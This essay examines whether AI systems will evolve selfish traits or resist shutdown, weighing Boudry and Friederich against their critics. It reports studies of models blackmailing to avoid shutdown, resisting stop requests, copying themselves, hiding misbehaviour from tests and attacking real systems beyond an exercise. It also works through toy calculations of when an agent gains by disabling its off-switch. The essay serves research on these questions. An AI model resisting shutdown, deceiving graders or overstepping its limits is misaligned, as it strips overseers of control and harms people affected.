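Their argument is weakest where AI systems start to direct their own development. Boudry and Friederich say that this would not be blind selection either, because an intelligent system would choose its successors with foresight. But dog breeding was a reassuring example because the breeders wanted friendly dogs, and an AI choosing its successors might want something else. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) analysed a mathematical model in which agents generate variants of themselves and keep the best. If the standard for "best" differs from what people intended, a wider search only makes the agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner, while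 their measured performance keeps improving.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Hendrycks could answer that competition leaves the breeders no choice. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, two dangerous industries that became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers avoid those that crash. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power is now among the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although critics once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Regulation and liability contributed to safety in both industries, so markets can reward safety if customers and governments demand it.

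They concede two differences between reactors and AI. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, whereas a general-purpose AI can do harm in countless ways, and engineers understand reactors much better than they understand neural networks. But they point out that breeders also worked for centuries without knowing any genetics, and that their selection wasn't blind even though it sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

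This is a good answer to the claim that competition always erodes safety. It is a weaker guide to AI, because plane crashes are public and planes fly the same way whether or not they are being inspected. An AI system that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards, in which case selection for safety would work only on the faults that testers can find.

### How much would breeders have to detect?

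An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose 1 percent of AI systems are selfish, and each leaves 10 percent more copies per generation than a system that isn't. The ratio of selfish systems to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After 50 generations it is about 117 to 99, so about 54 percent of the systems are selfish.

Now let breeders find and remove a share *d* of the selfish systems in every generation. The ratio then changes by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − *d*), and selfish systems decline if

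1.1 × (1 − *d*) < 1, that is, if *d* is greater than about 9 percent.

Breeders who catch 20 percent of selfish systems will nearly eliminate selfishness within 50 generations. If they catch only 5 percent, selfish systems make up about 8 percent of the total after 50 generations and 45 percent after 100. Breeders can therefore succeed with quite poor detection, which favours Boudry and Friederich. But they must discard selfish systems at a rate about 9 percentage points higher than harmless ones. If they discard 5 percent of the harmless systems by mistake, they need to catch almost 14 percent of the selfish ones.

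Selfish systems that hide their selfishness would lower *d*. Boudry and Friederich consider this objection and reply that a system must already be selfish to want to hide it, which threatens to make the argument circular. This reply fails against the example because the selfish 1 percent came from ordinary variation, and a Darwinian explanation does not have to show that selection produced the first rare variant. Hiding also does not require a motive. A system that happens to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere will survive testing, much as a moth benefits from the false eyes on its wings without knowing they deceive anyone.

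Their better reply is that the hiding would have to succeed for many generations, each a little more selfish than the last, while designers never responded effectively. In the example, *d* would have to stay below 9 percent throughout. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. Fifty generations is also a long time if a generation is a major release by a developer, though not if it is an agent copying itself. They add that a catastrophe caused by deceptive AI without this gradual build-up would fall outside their argument, because natural selection would not have caused it. So even if they are right, they have ruled out only one way AI could cause a disaster.

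### Breeders and ecosystems

Hendrycks's side gained support in 2026 from a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, two Hungarian evolutionary biologists, and Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher. According to the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone imposing it. Boudry draws a similar distinction between domestication and going feral, which means escaping human control of reproduction. The three researchers cite experiments such as Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there even though the programs were very simple.

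Boudry replied that May in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette, and in the essay about brooms on his own site. Both sides consider ecosystem scenarios dangerous but disagree about how close they are. They disagree, for example, about the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the better ones produce new versions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry objects that the system is a breeding programme, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce. He is right about who is in control, but these breeders select for programming skill rather than obedience, so the example is much less reassuring than dog breeding.

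Müller and his co-authors also argue that the analogy with domestic animals fails because farmers select for traits that do not affect control, such as the taste of milk, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, "closing the very gap that enables human control". But breeders selected dogs for their behaviour towards people, so this is not quite fair to the analogy. Boudry answers that chess computers became far better than grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This doesn't prove much either, because a chess program can act only on the board.

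They also object that Boudry assumes central control, even though anyone can copy and modify openly released models. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that breeders with different tastes should produce different kinds of AI rather than one selfish kind. This reply works for traits that only some breeders want, but not for traits that help a system spread under any breeder, and Hendrycks would say that being hard to switch off is one of these.

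Finally, they say that users may breed selfish traits back in by choosing systems that hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry considers this ordinary human misuse, like tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. He sees no more point in calling such systems selfish than in saying that poodle genes manipulate people who like fluffy dogs. This is reasonable as a point about explanation, but it doesn't help the people who are harmed.

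### What training selects for

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also maintained that current models already deceive. Boudry thinks they mostly just appear to. Language models learn from human writing, so they produce deceitful text where a human character would deceive, just as they declare love in a romance. In *What Does AI Want?*, he added that real deception must serve some interest. A gene has an interest in the relevant sense because what it does affects how many copies of it there will be, whereas a deployed model gains nothing by fooling anyone.

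That may be true of a deployed model, but it is less clearly so during training. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens the tendencies that led to high scores. These tendencies compete somewhat as variants do in natural selection. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether such training teaches models to aim for what the grader rewards instead of what developers or users want. The two aims are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

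The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. Earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

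If the models were only imitating human characters, as Boudry suggests, it is hard to see why further reinforcement learning should make them so much more sensitive to the grader. However, the result is limited because these versions of o3 had received no safety training and the strength of the trend varied between tests. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. This is evidence against treating the effect as a general consequence of reinforcement learning, though one negative result on a different model does not refute the original.

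Wanting a high score also differs from wanting to survive or spread. Some reward-seeking models might value approval for its own sake and others only as a way to avoid modification, and the test by Højmark and colleagues does not distinguish between them. The test is relevant to the dispute mainly because it concerns detection. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, described a model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because it expects the grader to notice. Such a model would pass the breeders' inspection for the wrong reason, and nobody could be sure how it would behave without a grader.

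Other researchers have begun to study how training spreads traits that nobody rewards. In a toy experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewarded a simple program for the quality of its actions. A second trait, which tended to accompany quality but was not rewarded, became more common. It became rarer when the researchers reversed the correlation, and the Price equation closely tracked both changes. Human breeders therefore control what they reward but not every trait that comes with it, which qualifies Boudry's inference that human selection will produce the traits humans want. The experiment does not show that selfishness is likely, because that depends on whether selfishness accompanies high scores.

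Teun van der Weij and colleagues want to measure such pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their mathematical framework for working out which features of training make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If the hypothesis is right, it weakens Boudry and Friederich's hope that testing AI in many different applications would shape it to many different human requirements, because a model could meet all of them by learning to do whatever earns a high grade.

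### Self-replication and going feral

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticism together with *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They wrote that testers can examine only what a complex AI does, not how it works, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in which models made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

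As Müller and colleagues acknowledge, evolution did not produce these abilities. For natural selection to act on them, the copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and survive outside human control for many generations. Still, the findings change the basis of Boudry's case. In 2023 he and Friederich could say that AI systems did not reproduce by themselves. If some now can, they remain domesticated only as long as people contain them. Boudry answered the point about testing by repeating that dog breeders, too, could judge only by results, but he did not discuss the studies of self-replication.

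He had already conceded in his essay about brooms that it was plausible some AI systems would go feral one day, by accident or through malice. He also accepted a warning from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that attempts to wipe out such systems would favour those best at escaping, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects a lasting arms race rather than the end of the world. Computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He admits that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but those animals had no clever allies, whereas people would have domesticated AIs to hunt the feral ones.

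The viruses are his best precedent, though they cannot devise new attacks by themselves as a capable AI might. Parasites are a weaker precedent because most need living hosts, whereas a feral AI would need computers and electricity but perhaps not people. His defence also depends on the domesticated systems being loyal, and therefore on how well their breeders can tell which ones are.

Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, according to which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry distrusts it because he believes that using it against nuclear power led to many deaths and that using it against genetically modified crops led to stunted growth and blindness, but he grants that truly catastrophic risks may justify a special rule. He supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Enforcing such rules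 would require a way to tell when AI breeding is turning into an ecosystem. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) called for measurable limits so that regulators can judge when an AI system's ability to evolve requires special controls.

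## Whether intelligent machines will resist being switched off

Boudry and Friederich had left aside instrumental convergence, which would give AI systems a reason to resist shutdown even without natural selection. Boudry took it up in March 2026 in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, an essay about the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL starts killing the crew when they decide to disconnect it after an error. Boudry argued that people find this plausible because they project animal instincts onto machines.

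### A means to almost any end

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the argument in 2008. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) restated it with a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. For similar reasons it should gather resources, improve its algorithms, copy itself and resist any change to its goal. Omohundro thinks this holds for almost any simple goal, apart from unusual ones such as turning oneself off. The British computer scientist Stuart Russell used the line "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead" to make the same point about a robot servant.

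The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. If a final goal lies some way in the future, an agent can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so even an agent that places no value on its own survival has a reason to survive. Bostrom considers keeping one's final goals more fundamental than survival, because if a program can copy itself, it need not matter which copy survives, as long as some copy has the same goal.

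Neither Bostrom nor Omohundro assumes that AI will resemble people. Bostrom's paper opens with a warning against that assumption, and one of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand. Omohundro had already answered the objection that his argument applies only to evolved systems, saying that it also covers companies and committees. He described the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so showing that designers could counteract them does not refute him.

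### Boudry's case for limited goals

Boudry begins with biology in the full essay, which Human Progress also published. Animal behavior ultimately traces back to what helped ancestors' genes reach the next generation. An animal usually has to stay alive to reproduce, so almost all animals evolved a lasting urge to survive, with a few exceptions such as the honeybee that dies when it stings. Humans also resist anyone who tries to override their goals. Until recently, the only known goal-directed agents had evolved, so people are tempted to assume that a machine's goals will be just as persistent.

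His counterexample is a chess program. Saying that it "wants" to win helps to predict its moves, but its goal covers only one game or even one move. No chess program resists a reboot, even when it is about to deliver mate. Language models, he adds, respond only when queried and are "completely indifferent" to interruption. For more capable systems, he recommends conditional, time-limited goals that an AI pursues only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. Designers might also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown or reprogramming sets the system's reward to zero.

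Boudry's example is an ordinary chess program, which has no representation of the power switch, whereas Omohundro's is a robot with a model of what the switch does. Boudry's example therefore cannot show what a system would do if it understood that someone was about to stop its work.

Boudry's recommendation about conditional goals is more important, but it concerns what designers should do. Developers do not write goals into a language model as they would a line of code. They train the model and then test how it behaves, so they may aim for a conditional goal and get something else.

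### What a zero-reward rule would achieve

Imagine an agent that simply maximises its expected reward. Finishing its task is worth 1, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off first. It could disable the switch in advance, which always works but costs 0.05. These numbers are only an illustration. Without Boudry's rule, the agent compares

leaving the switch alone: 0.80
disabling it: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

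and disables the switch. Under the rule, it gets no reward for the task if anyone detects what it did. If the probability of detection is *p*, disabling the switch still pays when

(1 − *p*) − 0.05 > 0.80, that is, if *p* is less than 15 percent.

So the rule works if detection is reasonably good. It works much less well once the order to stop has arrived, because it takes away only what the agent would have lost by obeying. An agent that obeys gets nothing for its unfinished task, and one that resists and is caught also gets nothing, minus the 0.05 it used up by resisting. Resisting is therefore the better choice for the agent unless the chance of detection is above 95 percent.

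A negative reward for detected resistance would deter it better. If that reward were −9 instead of 0, the agent would obey the shutdown order whenever the chance of detection exceeded 9.5 percent. Designers could also give the full reward for stopping when told to, but an agent with a difficult task might then earn the most reward by provoking its own shutdown. Real models need not calculate like this, but training has the same weakness because a grader can penalise only the resistance it detects.

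### The shutdown problem

Philosophers and computer scientists had worked on this problem for a decade before Boudry's essay. Thorstad (2026) reviews their arguments in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to build "corrigible" agents. Such agents tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not deceive their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct them as they develop. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) posed the narrower problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

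Thornley proved that this is hard to combine with some ordinary assumptions about rational choice. Suppose an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

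Boudry in effect rejects that last assumption, since his rule gives the agent a reason to avoid tampering. Thornley considered this solution and argued that it would be difficult to train agents to have such an aversion. David Thorstad, who doubts that shutdown is as hard as many people fear, replies that the aversion needs special training only if the agent otherwise cares little about what people want. He compares an agent with his dog, which prefers to eat what it finds in the street but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that something has gone wrong, so an agent that cares about the consequences may come to prefer stopping. This is a better defence than Boudry's, but it requires the agent to have good goals, whereas Boudry hopes that the agent will have only limited ones.

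Thornley's own proposal is the closest thing to Boudry's limited goals. He wants agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. If it runs for five steps, such an agent would rather collect two coins than one, but it has no preference between one coin in two steps and two coins in five. It would therefore have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way in grid games where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The agents learned to choose almost randomly between short and long runs and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either.

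Thorstad objects that this makes the agent less effective. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, the trained agent will average about 50, while an ordinary agent will take the 100. Boudry says it would "obviously be foolish" to build an AI that resists its maker, but he does not consider how much less effective an AI that doesn't resist might be. If Hendrycks is right about competition, some developers will be reluctant to accept that loss.

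### Doubts about convergence

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives Boudry a different kind of support. Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would demand too much of them and would probably fail. Similarly, it would be irrational for an AI that only wants to deliver milk as soon as possible to gather resources first.

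Gallow then supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices the agent would be more likely to make than chance alone would predict. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, but he does find biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping more choices open for later, and preserving one's present desires. The lack of a survival bias supports Boudry, but the bias towards preserving desires does not, because he also wants AI to accept reprogramming. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to systems that developers train to finish tasks, since such systems are more likely than an agent with random desires to have goals that an interruption would frustrate.

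Arguments on the other side face the same difficulty. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed mathematically that, in certain settings, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes make avoiding shutdown the best choice for an agent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking (2026)* objects that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values is weak evidence of how that agent will behave. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar took training into account but assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. Thorstad answers that a model which has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one. Gallow concludes that the question needs less speculation and more empirical work, some of which now exists.

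### The blackmail test

The best-known experiment came in 2025 from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Claude managed a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at five o'clock. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Other companies' models did much the same, and VentureBeat reported blackmail rates between 65 and 96 percent for leading models when their goals conflicted with the company's and they also faced replacement. The researchers thought the similar behaviour across models pointed to a risk in language models generally. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic also stressed that it had deliberately limited the models' choices.

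Boudry argues that Claude was continuing a story when it resorted to blackmail, and he explains other apparent deception by language models the same way. Every detail of the story pointed towards blackmail, he says, and sympathetic colleagues in it even mourned the AI's shutdown as if a friend were about to die. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who regards such behaviour as role-play that depends heavily on context. But Boudry doesn't think role-play is harmless. Since a model can slip into something "functionally equivalent to deception", he advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email or bank accounts.

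Boudry's reading fits this test well. Models from different companies behaved alike, but that doesn't count against his reading, because they have all learned from stories about blackmailers. The test can't show that he is right, though, because a model would have acted the same way whether it was trying to save itself, achieve its assigned goal or complete the story. One of the researchers, Benjamin Wright, told VentureBeat that an AI might act against its company "to preserve itself or accomplish what it thinks it should do". Only tests in which these aims lead to different behaviour could tell them apart.

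### Stop requests during ordinary work

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and continued in 88 to 95 percent of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction took priority over everything else.

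Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then told three models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. One would expect the opposite from a drive to survive. The models had apparently been trying to finish their assignment under unclear instructions. Role-play explains the resistance less well than it explains the blackmail, because a list of mathematics problems gives a model no villain to play and hardly any story to follow.

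A larger study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), reduced the ambiguity by giving models a way to check that each request to stop was genuine. It inserted the requests into records of programming work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent on records of real developers' work. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7 percent on one set, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 percent.

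Without the check, Qwen's rate on the same set was 47.5 percent and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 percent. Some of this was reasonable caution about fake requests. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none. But such caution cannot explain every failure, because according to the developers' records, about 61 percent of the refusals and delays came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

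The models often explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. After a warning about its budget, one of them, Kimi K3, wrote: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Such explanations may not reveal the real cause, but the pattern of refusals gives little sign of a survival drive. In the developers' records, models resisted a plain request to stop working more often than any message announcing their termination. On one set of tasks, however, they resisted a scheduled termination most.

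These results contradict Boudry's statement that language models are completely indifferent to interruption, although most of the models he had in mind usually stop. The results fit Russell's example of the coffee robot better than that of HAL. But the study tested only goals that the models received in their instructions. It also tested only their response to a request that had already arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would have scored perfectly.

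### Reckless work and attention to training

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, also describes four real incidents in which Claude models pursued a task too far and broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that real computers installed. It kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

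Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning but no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Some models tried to stop, and one attacked outsiders after failing to abort its task. Since nobody was trying to shut the models down, the incidents are little direct evidence about whether they would try to survive. They do show that a model can do serious harm while pursuing a limited goal. Boudry could fairly say that the models were playing the attacker's role they were assigned. But Claude Opus 4.7, the model that recognised its target as a real company, attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that it was responding to its understanding of the assignment as well as to the story.

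Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of Apollo Research report a finding that bears on Bostrom's claim about preserving goals. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), they describe how GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasons about how its present actions might affect later training, although nobody had asked it to and the tasks did not mention training. For instance, it considered that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely in future. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over.

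This is closer to protecting goals than to wanting to survive. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. It could also be imitation, since people have written a lot about AI systems that try to outwit their training. Even so, the case fits poorly with Boudry's picture of models whose concerns end with the current exchange.

### What would count against role-play?

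Boudry's work on immunizing strategies gives a reason to ask what behaviour would count as evidence against his view of AI. If every alarming action is explained as role-play and every harmless one as good design, no behaviour could show that a model has goals of its own. His broader theory is easier to test because it implies that AI will not acquire a robust drive to survive unless blind selection produces one.

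If a model resists shutdown because it is playing a role, its resistance should fade when researchers make the story less dramatic, and it should change with the genre even when the consequences stay the same. If the model is pursuing a task, its resistance should rise when stopping would ruin the work and fall when another system is ready to finish it, whatever the story. If it has a drive to survive, it should resist even after its work is complete or safely handed over. Researchers would need to see this in many undramatic settings, because a single case could result from how the test was worded.

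They would also need to hide the test. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment evaluation results. Biyani and colleagues made some progress with tests built from developers' records, which other AI models, acting as judges, found about as hard to distinguish from real use as genuine transcripts. Some models still resisted shutdown in those tests, which counts against role-play as a general explanation. Nobody has yet reported the stronger pattern that would count against Boudry's claim about survival. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument does not depend on that pattern, because they hold that an agent with no attachment to its own existence may still resist shutdown to finish a task.
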